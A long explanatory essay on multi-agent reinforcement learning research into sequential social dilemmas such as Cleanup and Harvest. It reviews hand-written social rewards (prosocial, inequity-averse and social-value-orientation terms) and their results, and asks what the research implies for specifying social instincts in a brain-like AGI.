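# What sequential social dilemma research can teach about building social instincts into brain-like AGI

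## Social dilemma games, innate drives and what a specification must contain

A sequential social dilemma is a game, played over many steps, in which each agent earns more by acting selfishly but a group of selfish agents ends up worse off than a group of cooperative ones. Most look like simple video games in which coloured squares move around a grid, pick apples and sometimes fire beams at one another. Since 2017, AI researchers have put learning programs into such grids to see whether they learn to cooperate. When the programs did not, researchers often added terms based on human envy, guilt or generosity to their rewards.

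A separate line of AI safety research concerns brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and plans by the same broad principles as the human brain. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, and nobody knows one that would make it care about people. Humans do care about people, at least sometimes, and innate social instincts seem to be part of the reason. One proposal is therefore to work out how those instincts operate and write something similar into the AGI. Researchers who study social dilemma games have already written crude social instincts into code and observed the results.

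### Learning from reward

Both fields are based on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes something, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

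The reward function is the code that computes the reward. It is short but has a large effect on what a program learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It becomes superb at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superb at losing if the signs are swapped.

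### From two prisoners to a field of apples

The textbook social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. As Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues describe it in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so two rational suspects both testify, and each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

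Game theorists label the payoffs R (both cooperate), P (both defect), S (I cooperate, you defect) and T (I defect, you cooperate). A two-player game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and players are tempted to defect out of greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

Cooperating in this game is a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real-life cooperation is a long course of behaviour that people have to learn, with only partial information about what others are doing. They kept the inequalities but applied "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. To test a game, they sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play them against each other for full episodes, and enter the average returns in the four cells of the table. If the table satisfies the inequalities, the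 game is a sequential social dilemma. Someone still has to sort the policies, and because cooperativeness comes in degrees, that means choosing a measurable behaviour and setting a threshold.

Their two games show why the change was useful. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and either can temporarily remove the other from play by hitting it twice with a beam, which brings no reward in itself. After 40 million training steps, agents that had learned amid scarcity fired often, while those that had learned amid plenty mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and get a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Both games can yield payoff tables of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, so classical theory would treat them as the same situation. Yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The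 hard skill is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. This matters for any attempt to instil kindness by reward, because a learner can fail to find the kind policy even when the reward favours it.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players N. Picture one player choosing while ℓ of the others cooperate. Let C(ℓ) be what that player earns by cooperating and D(ℓ) what it earns by defecting. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

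- C(N−1) > D(0), so that universal cooperation beats universal defection;
- C(N−1) > C(0), so that universal cooperation beats being the lone cooperator whom everyone exploits;
- D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when ℓ is small (fear), when ℓ is large (greed), or in both cases.

Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if, in addition, defecting is the best choice over any sufficiently short horizon. Nobody can work out the two curves by hand for a video game, so they estimated them by training agents under altered rules. In one game, they forced some agents to show restraint by blocking them from picking apples in sparse areas. In the other, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both games met the conditions.

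### Cleanup and Harvest

Those two games, Harvest and Cleanup, became the standard. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, five agents share a grid, and each sees only a 15 × 15 window around itself. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1. Every agent also has a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss has no penalty. Agents receive no other extrinsic rewards, meaning rewards that come from the game.

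In Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how clean a river elsewhere on the map is. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. The growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at saturation. (The paper's appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125x for saturation x, which would mean that more waste brings more apples. The main text correctly says the opposite.) Each episode starts with the river past saturation, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river.

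An agent gets no reward for cleaning the river, and while it is there, the apples it helps grow go to whoever is in the field. If enough others clean, an agent gets more apples by staying in the field, but if every agent reasons that way, they all get zero. Selfish learners also have trouble discovering that cleaning is useful, because any benefit arrives many steps later and depends on what four other agents do before then.

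Harvest has no river. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it, counting horizontal and vertical moves:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the reset. Good harvesters pick from dense clusters and spare the apples that link one patch to the next. But an agent that spares an apple gives up a sure reward, and a neighbour can then eat the apple. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that in Cleanup the cleaners give up reward and everybody benefits, while in Harvest every agent faces the same temptation.

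*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes in some detail how selfish learners behave under such rules in the Commons Game, the forerunner of Harvest. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through a collapse. At the start of training the agents moved at random and did rather well. By around the 900th episode they had become efficient harvesters, and at the low point they gathered less than half as much as they had by moving at random. The harvest later recovered to slightly above its original level, but little of the recovery came from restraint. The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also interprets the result as sustainability through the exclusion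 of rivals. Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with the fine, and their purely selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest.

The rules vary between papers, so scores are not always comparable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the usual apple rewards and fines but includes a harder Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), using the cleaning beam deducts 1 from an agent's reward, and a penalty hit also removes the target for 25 steps. The dilemmas are still difficult. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models on extended versions of both games, and none fully resolved either one. One agent's reasoning included the sentence, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

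### What the game researchers wanted

Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand which biases in individual humans lead to cooperation in groups, and to build agents with those biases in the hope that they would handle complicated group tasks in a human-like way. These aims partly explain why they did not try to keep the orchard full by rewarding every agent with the group's total. Doing so would assume away what they were studying, which is how concern for others can arise in an individual. They also raise the practical objections that an agent would be rewarded for things it did not contribute to, a problem that grows with the size of the group, and that in realistic settings it may not have access to everyone's rewards.

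The 2017 work was even more detached. Leibo and colleagues set out to describe what happens when selfish learners meet, and they suggested that their agents model only cooperation that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation. In their account for general readers, they mention the economy, traffic and the environment as systems the research might help people manage.

None of this research was meant as a plan for aligning AGI, and it would be unfair to fault it for failing as one. But its aims shaped the evidence it produced. Researchers studying group outcomes have little need to establish why an agent cooperates, and a habit model doesn't show what an agent that plans ahead would do with the same reward.

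### The reward function slot

In *Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series first published in 2022, Byrnes divides the brain in two according to which parts learn from scratch, meaning that they begin with random or empty contents, as an untrained neural network does. Those parts form the Learning Subsystem, which is more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains circuits that the genome lays down. One of its main jobs is to supply the brain's reward function, which includes dozens of innate drives that make pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by another scientist in Asterisk, calls the scheme a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature.

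Byrnes also makes a stronger claim, that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from those innate rewards. The new version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives several arguments for this. If the game-playing program MuZero gets zero reward for everything, it will make random moves forever and never start pursuing a cause. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting, and others that orchestrate aggression. A cortex that only learns to predict its inputs acquires beliefs about how things are, and on Hume's view such beliefs alone can never yield a belief about how things ought to be.

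Many people would disagree. Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex has innate specialised machinery. If they are right, some of human decency may depend on inborn structure outside the reward function, and an engineer who copied only the rewards would miss it.

If Byrnes is right, the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, and the programmers can put anything they like in it. He argues that with the wrong code, the AGI will be indifferent to whether people live or die. Obvious choices fail in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a penalty for lying amounts to a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies that something detects.

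Human social drives are attractive because they are an existing example of a reward function that sometimes leads to compassion and norm-following. But they are a poor blueprint. The circuit that Byrnes proposes as the source of compassion would also produce spite towards enemies. People also grow up with human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, and an AGI might have none of these. Giving an AGI a human upbringing would not be enough either. *Two paths forward*, a later post in the series, treats it as a tempting mistake to think that a loving human family is all a safe AGI needs.

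Two products of that proposed circuit matter most for AGI. The first is Sympathy Reward, which Byrnes describes in *Social drives 1* (2025). It is the pleasure we feel when a friend or someone we admire seems to feel good, and the displeasure we feel when they seem to feel bad. Just imagining how they feel can trigger it. Most obviously, it makes us want others to be happy and not to suffer.

*Social drives 2* (2025) describes Approval Reward, which is pleasure when such people seem to feel good about us or what we are doing, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad about either. Byrnes attributes the pursuit of credit, status and social norms to it. Imagined approval is also slightly rewarding, so people learn to imagine themselves as an admirer would see them, and he takes this to be the root of pride.

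Both remain hypotheses. Byrnes first sketched the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he calls his particular examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", but says he is much more confident in the two-subsystem picture behind them.

### The parts of a specification

Byrnes writes that a good theory of human social instincts would ideally look like legible pseudocode, a plain outline of a program. Anyone who wants to get from there to a running system has to supply six things: a formula, its weights, its inputs, a training world, an account of the motives that result, and tests. A toy example for Cleanup shows what each involves. Pay every agent its own extrinsic reward r plus a share w of the average reward of the others:

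uᵢ = rᵢ + w · (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

Even a formula this bland involves a moral choice. Because it uses an average, it counts four apples for one agent the same as one apple for each of four agents. Inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than others, would treat the two cases differently.

The weight w sets how much an agent values other agents' rewards relative to its own. With five players and w = 0.5, an agent gains as much from eight apples that others eat as from one that it eats itself. Fining another agent lowers the punisher's reward by 1 when w = 0, but by 7.25 when w = 0.5, because the target's loss of 50 takes away a further 6.25. A programmer who raised w to encourage cleaning would also discourage punishment, perhaps without noticing.

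The inputs to a social drive also differ between simulators and brains. In a simulator, the other agents' rewards are variables, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe a smoothed record of everyone's rewards. Brains have no such direct access to each other, so an innate circuit has to find signs of other people's feelings among learned patterns that carry no labels. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

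The training world covers the rules, the partners and each agent's tools. In Gathering, changing how fast apples reappeared was enough to turn peaceful learners aggressive, with no change to the reward function.

The programmer does not write the agent's motives. Byrnes separates an innate drive (the circuit), a reward (the signal it sends) and a desire (a learned idea that was active just before the reward and now seems good in itself). One drive can support very different desires. For example, a person who feels bad at the sight of a suffering friend can get relief by helping or by looking away. An agent with the toy formula might come to value other agents' meals, clean water, or the habit of walking to the river, and these desires could all look alike in an ordinary game of Cleanup.

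Tests have to tell such cases apart, and the usual score, collective return (the sum of all agents' rewards), is not enough alone. In the Commons Game, it rose while the agents were shooting one another, and Perolat and colleagues could explain the rise only because they also counted how many agents were still in play.

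## Hand-written social rewards and how they produce cooperation

The toy formula for Cleanup, an agent's own reward plus a share of everyone else's average reward, is almost the same as one that researchers have used since 2017. Inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO) are about as popular. SVO penalises an agent for straying from a preferred ratio between its own reward and that of others. All three formulas fit on a line or two. A programmer writes the formula before training and doesn't change it while the agents learn, and the simulator supplies the other agents' rewards.

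Researchers call such additions intrinsic motivation. In reinforcement learning, the phrase covers any interpretable term added to a reward function (*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, 2025).

### Adding other agents' rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

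Uᵢ = (1 − k) · Rᵢ + k · Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own reward, Rⱼ its partner's, and k the weight on the partner. An agent with k = 0 is selfish, one with k = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with k = 1 ignores its own. With more than two players, the programmer has to choose between the sum and the average of the rewards. A sum would make an agent in a large group nearly indifferent to its own reward, so they used the average.

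Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the formula mainly on the Stag Hunt. Each of two players either hunts a stag, which gives a high reward only if both hunt, or forages, which gives a modest reward regardless. Even a selfish player does best by hunting if its partner hunts, so the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will. With k = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the player's reward now also reflects its partner's loss from hunting alone. They proved that raising either player's k makes learners more likely to end up hunting together. A single prosocial agent can therefore lead a selfish partner to hunt, and get a higher reward itself as a result.

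The effect weakened as the games became more complicated. When five players formed a star, with one in the middle connected to the other four, making only the central player prosocial helped a lot. When everyone played with everyone else, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where rewards depended on the player who made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated badly.

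Cleanup and Harvest are harder still, because a selfish agent gains by defecting even when everyone else cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in such a game. They also point out that when an agent has little effect on other agents' rewards, those rewards are mostly noise to it, which slows its learning.

How generous would agents have to be? Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured this in seven-player versions of both games. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives an equal cut of what the others give up:

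Rᵢ′ = s · Rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

They describe this as a contract to exchange rewards, but to the learning algorithm it is the same as a prosocial preference with k = 1 − s. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time, and then lowered s in stages until the group reached its best performance. They started with selfish agents to make the test difficult.

In Harvest, groups cooperated only once s, the share of its own rewards that each agent keeps, was lowered to 0.29. Collective return averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, s had to fall to 0.25, at which point an apple eaten by another agent counts half as much as an apple of one's own. Lowering s further did not improve results in either game. Groups that started from a policy learned alone, without selfish habits towards others, cooperated at slightly higher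 values of s.

In the toy formula, w would have to be about 2.4 in Harvest and 3 in Cleanup. With w = 3 and the usual fines, punishing someone in a group of seven would lower an agent's reward by 26, so an agent generous enough to clean the river would have almost no reason to punish those who don't.

Willis and colleagues also tried a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which some mushrooms reward whoever eats them and others reward the whole group. Sharing rewards didn't help. One type of mushroom that benefits everyone is also the best choice for a selfish agent, because eating one makes more of them grow. Selfish learners didn't learn this unless the researchers introduced the other players gradually. Their apparent selfishness was partly a failure to learn, so a social reward term was the wrong remedy.

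Prosocial rewards can also produce a very unequal division of labour, because averaging rewards across the group does not penalise inequality. In one of the Cleanup groups that Willis and colleagues recorded, an agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that its prosocial Cleanup groups had a collective return of 1,530 while the poorest agent got nothing.

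### Penalising inequality

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain a puzzle from laboratory experiments. People take free rides when they can, but groups whose members can punish free riders keep cooperating, even though the punishers pay for it. Their explanation was that some people care about equity. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i has the utility

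Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term adds up how far the player is behind each player who has more, and the β term adds up how far it is ahead of each player who has less. Hughes and colleagues call these reductionist models of envy and guilt.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1. Someone with a higher β would throw away some of their own money just to reduce their lead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. The estimates varied widely, and about 40% of those for envy were zero or negative, so the model's assumptions about people are far from universal.

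The formula needs a change before it can work in a video game. Two agents seldom eat at the same moment, so a step-by-step comparison would make whoever has just eaten look rich for one step and poor the next. Hughes and colleagues compare reward traces instead, which are decaying running sums of each agent's rewards:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the usual discount factor and λ a further setting for how quickly the past fades. An agent's utility at each step is its reward at that step, minus the envy and guilt terms calculated from the traces. (The guilt term printed in their paper has muddled subscripts, but the original formula makes the meaning clear.)

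They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These weights can't be compared directly with the human averages, even though they are nominally eleven times the average envy and less than a sixth of the average guilt, because a trace counts the same apple repeatedly. If the trace shrinks by 4% per step, for example, an apple's contributions to it add up to 25 over time. An agent that eats one apple while the others eat none then loses 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 to guilt, which is more than it gained from the apple. A weight copied from human experiments would therefore have a quite different effect in the game, so anyone specifying a social instinct has to set its strength together with how slowly its trace fades. Guilt is also easy to set too high, and when Mohamed and colleagues tried a strong guilt weight in Cleanup, their agents stopped eating.

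A worked example shows what envy can do. Suppose that four of five agents have traces of 0 and the fifth, the leader, has 16. One of the four can do nothing, eat an apple, or fine the leader, which costs it 1 and the leader 50. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, and ignoring one step of decay, the results are:

| Action | Own reward | Own trace | Leader's trace | Utility this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 16 | −20 |
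| Eat an apple | +1 | 1 | 16 | −17.8 |
| Fine the leader | −1 | −1 | −34 | −5.2 |

If the agent does nothing, it is 16 behind one agent, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × 16 = 20. If it fires, it loses 1 for firing, 3.75 for being 1 behind each of the three bystanders, and about 0.41 in guilt for being 33 ahead of the former leader. The fine improves its utility by 14.8, while the apple improves it by only 2.2. Yet nobody has grown or eaten anything, and the fine has reduced the group's total reward by 51.

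The bystanders do even better. They gave up no reward, and their utility rises from −20 to about −0.4, so each envious agent would prefer someone else to fire. The former leader, if it has the same weights, is now far behind everyone and would gain about 38 in utility by fining a bystander, so retaliation is likely. When Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents in Harvest, the average collective return ended at −1,935, and the agents had almost stopped harvesting or were firing at one another.

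### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Despite these dangers, inequity aversion worked at least some of the time in the original experiments. Hughes and colleagues compared selfish learners with groups that included guilty or envious agents, and varied how many of the five agents in a group had the extra reward term. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience.

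| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain, but only if most of the group is guilty | Small gain, even with five guilty agents |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent, but with heavy losses to fines |

In the successful Cleanup groups, all five agents were guilty and two of them regularly removed large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its guilt, because it makes apples grow for agents that have fewer. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine others, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

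Harvest requires restraint, which guilt did little to teach. Who is ahead at any moment depends on where the apples happen to be, so the guilt penalty has little to do with whether an agent is harvesting too fast. The envious agent fined agents that pulled ahead, which in Harvest are often the ones eating too much, and the others learned to hold back. The group ate many more apples in total, but Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" because the fines destroyed so much of the reward. They note that people in laboratory games similarly waste resources on punishment.

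The four selfish agents in such a group had not become any less selfish. They harvested slowly because harvesting quickly had become expensive.

Hughes and colleagues also offer a short calculation about why guilt needs company. Suppose that over a short period a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d, and that a fraction f of a large group cooperates. A defector is then f(d − c) ahead of the average, so a guilty defector's utility is

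d − βf(d − c)

This is lower than c only if βf is greater than 1. With an effective guilt weight of 1.25, cooperating becomes the better choice only when at least 80% of the group cooperates. Selfish defectors incur no such penalty, so agents with the guilt penalty have to make up that 80% themselves. The calculation also requires a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people, although the 0.05 used in the experiments has a much stronger effect than its size suggests because the traces apply the penalty repeatedly. The calculation is only a sketch, since it gives all cooperators one fixed payoff and so cannot represent real Cleanup groups, which do well with two dedicated cleaners out of five.

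Hughes and colleagues meant the social penalty to give agents faster feedback as well as to change which choice brings the most reward. The harm from overharvesting and the benefit of cleaning arrive too late for selfish learners to connect them easily with their causes, whereas a social penalty arrives almost at once. They describe it as an "early warning system" that lets agents learn good long-term behaviour without working out the long-term consequences.

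When they tested this by delaying the social term, the benefit disappeared for both guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. The result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because a delay makes any reward harder to learn from, even one that doesn't act as an early warning. Still, it adds to the doubt about whether results from such learners carry over to an AGI that plans ahead. Such an AGI wouldn't need the early warning. It would respond to the formula's long-run reward, and the example with the fines shows that the formula can reward harming whoever is ahead.

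Hughes and colleagues list other weaknesses. Guilty agents are "quite exploitable", which is why a few of them in a selfish group achieve so little. The agents also compare the rewards everyone has already received, when it might be better to compare the rewards everyone can expect. An agent that has just spent 50 steps cleaning counts as poor, even if it is about to collect many apples.

### Preferring a ratio

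Social value orientation is a measure from social psychology of how people like to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward term. They plot an agent's own reward on one axis and the average reward of the others on the other axis, and measure the angle of the resulting point:

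θ = arctan(average reward of others / own reward)

If the agent has everything, the angle is 0°. If it has the same as the others' average, the angle is 45°, and if only the others have anything, it is 90°. Every agent has a preferred angle, θ_SVO, and maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_SVO − θ|

As in the work on inequity aversion, the angle comes from smoothed rewards.

McKee and colleagues call agents with a preferred angle of 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic. These names overstate the agents' concern for others, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. A 45° agent meets its target equally well whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. A 90° agent can reach its target by giving up apples, even if nobody else gets them. Only the separate rᵢ term favours having more apples, and it counts only the agent's own.

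They trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with clearly separate patches of apples. Five agents at a time came together for an episode of 1,000 steps, after which the groups changed. In uniform populations all 30 agents had the same preferred angle. In mixed populations the angles varied around an average, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. These are some of the average results at the end of training, where an equality score of 1 means equal shares and 0 means that one agent got everything:

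| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° groups in Cleanup, whose agents want equal shares, were almost as badly off as the selfish ones. The formula may explain why. When one agent cleans and another eats, the cleaner's angle moves towards 90° and the eater's towards 0°, so both move away from 45° and are penalised from the first successful cleaning.

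Uniform 90° groups did better, but a few agents received most of the apples. McKee and colleagues explain that all the agents prefer others to have the rewards, but some agents have to collect them. Most worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting apples, against their own preference. McKee and colleagues therefore also looked at the median agent's return. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in the mixed populations and 4.2 in the uniform ones. In HarvestPatch, the averages were 27.8 and 15.8.

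To see how the preferences affected behaviour, they watched 100 episodes from one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher angles removed more pollution and more often left the orchard to clean while apples were still in sight. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvest over more patches. Overall, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their preferred angles implied.

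McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps because agents with different preferences more easily settle who does what. The evidence from Cleanup is weaker than the 1,939 figure makes it seem. They trained no uniform groups at 75°, so the best mixed groups differ from the uniform 90° groups in average preference as well as diversity. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed groups averaged 6 and uniform groups 1, both close to failure. Among the mixed groups, a wider spread of preferences did not reliably improve the median return in Cleanup, though it seemed to help in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high. They also chose w by testing it on uniform 90° groups, so it may have suited the other populations less well.

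Later work uses the same name for a different formula. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the reward of an agent with angle θ as

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ · cos θ + (average reward of others) · sin θ

With this formula, the reward rises when everyone gets more. Apart from an overall scaling, it is the toy formula with w = tan θ, so the weights that Willis and colleagues found necessary correspond to angles of about 67° in Harvest and 72° in Cleanup. Readers who see a report that "SVO agents" cooperated need to check which formula the agents had, because one of them does not depend on whether the group is rich or poor.

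Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles from −15° (mildly competitive) to 75° on grid versions of the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. The agents developed clearly different habits, and those with high angles cooperated more. The researchers then trained a selfish newcomer against them. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to defect against everyone. The generous agents cooperated no matter what their partner did, since nothing in their reward taught them to make cooperation conditional, so the newcomer had nothing to gain by cooperating with them.

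### Combining altruism with fairness

Prosocial rewards tolerate a group in which one agent does all the work, and both inequity aversion and the original SVO term can favour equal shares of very little. An obvious idea is to reward high totals and equal shares in the same formula. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this with a function that economists often use to combine goods. For two agents it is

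u = (a · R_self^ρ + (1 − a) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so the agent is indifferent to equality. (The paper says this happens at ρ = 0, which contradicts its own formula.) As ρ falls, the worse-off agent counts for more. R stands for the discounted rewards from the current step onwards, so an agent that is cleaning now gets credit for apples it will eat later. This addresses Hughes and colleagues' objection to looking only at past rewards.

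In Cleanup, the authors used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Here is how an agent with these settings would value three ways of splitting 20 apples, compared with a plain weighted sum:

| Own apples | Other's apples | Weighted sum | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

The weighted sum favours giving everything away, and the fairness setting favours an equal split. Doubling everyone's apples doubles the agent's utility, so an equal split of many apples gives it more utility than an equal split of few.

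The authors posted the paper in July 2026, but it uses a 2022 conference format and compares the method only with older ones. They trained pairs of agents ten times on the harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam is unreliable. With the new method, both agents ended up cleaning in nine of the ten runs, compared with two for inequity aversion and none for selfish agents or agents that shared the average reward. The new agents earned 0.31 per step as a group, compared with 0.18 for shared reward, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfish agents. In Harvest, the figures in the same order were 0.72, 0.58, 0.43 and 0.49, but the authors trained each method with only one random seed.

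Pairs with a shared reward spent almost as much time cleaning, but one agent did all of it. With a beam that fails half the time, two part-time cleaners got more apples from the same effort. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. Part of the advantage therefore comes from using a game in which sharing the work is efficient.

The two settings were also varied separately. In Cleanup, less selfish agents cleaned more, but agents with almost no concern for themselves ended up with very unequal rewards and work. A stronger preference for fairness evened out both but hardly changed the pair's total cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, fairness made no clear difference until ρ reached −10, and even then it only partly prevented the decline. Equal shares are easy to achieve in Harvest because agents can strip the orchard together and all end up with the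 same small amount.

They mention that their agents rarely punished free riders. That may not matter much with only two agents, but in a larger group, a few selfish members could exploit the generous ones. The experiments did not test this.

### Matching the term to the game

A one-line reward term can change what a group of learners does. It can raise a Cleanup population's return from near zero to almost 2,000, and one envious agent can keep four selfish ones from destroying an orchard. But envy didn't help in Cleanup, and guilt worked when the whole group had it but failed when only a few members did. Fehr and Schmidt found something similar in their theory of human behaviour, where the economic environment determined whether fair-minded or selfish people shaped how the group behaved. Differences between agents also matter. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) reports that both inequity aversion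 and SVO do worse than adjusted versions when some agents get more than others for the same apple.

The researchers dealt with this by trying many weights on a game, keeping those that worked best, and reporting how well they did on the same game. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a social reward can produce cooperation at all. It would be a poor way to design an AGI's reward function, because nobody can run human society a few dozen times with different weights on envy and keep the best result.

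The three formulas also cover only part of what Byrnes thinks matters in people. Prosocial reward is the closest to Sympathy Reward, since it rewards an agent when another agent gains. None of the three contains anything like Approval Reward, which depends on what others think of the agent, not on what they have. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* comes closest, with a term that mainly penalises an agent for having a worse reputation than its peers. Reputation in that model is based on how much each agent has contributed, which a simulator can count directly.

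## Letting evolution set the social reward

Researchers can set the weights in a social reward by trying many and keeping the best. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* used a sweep over settings to choose ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and ρ = 0.6 in Harvest, which means a stronger concern for equality in Cleanup. An evolutionary algorithm automates this search. It keeps a population of reward functions, lets agents learn under each one, copies the reward functions that led to good results, and makes small random changes to the copies. Natural selection presumably gave animals hunger and affection in a similar way, so evolved rewards might also help us understand where human social drives came from.

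Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the idea in general form. Take a learning agent, a distribution of environments it may be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of the agent as it learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment.

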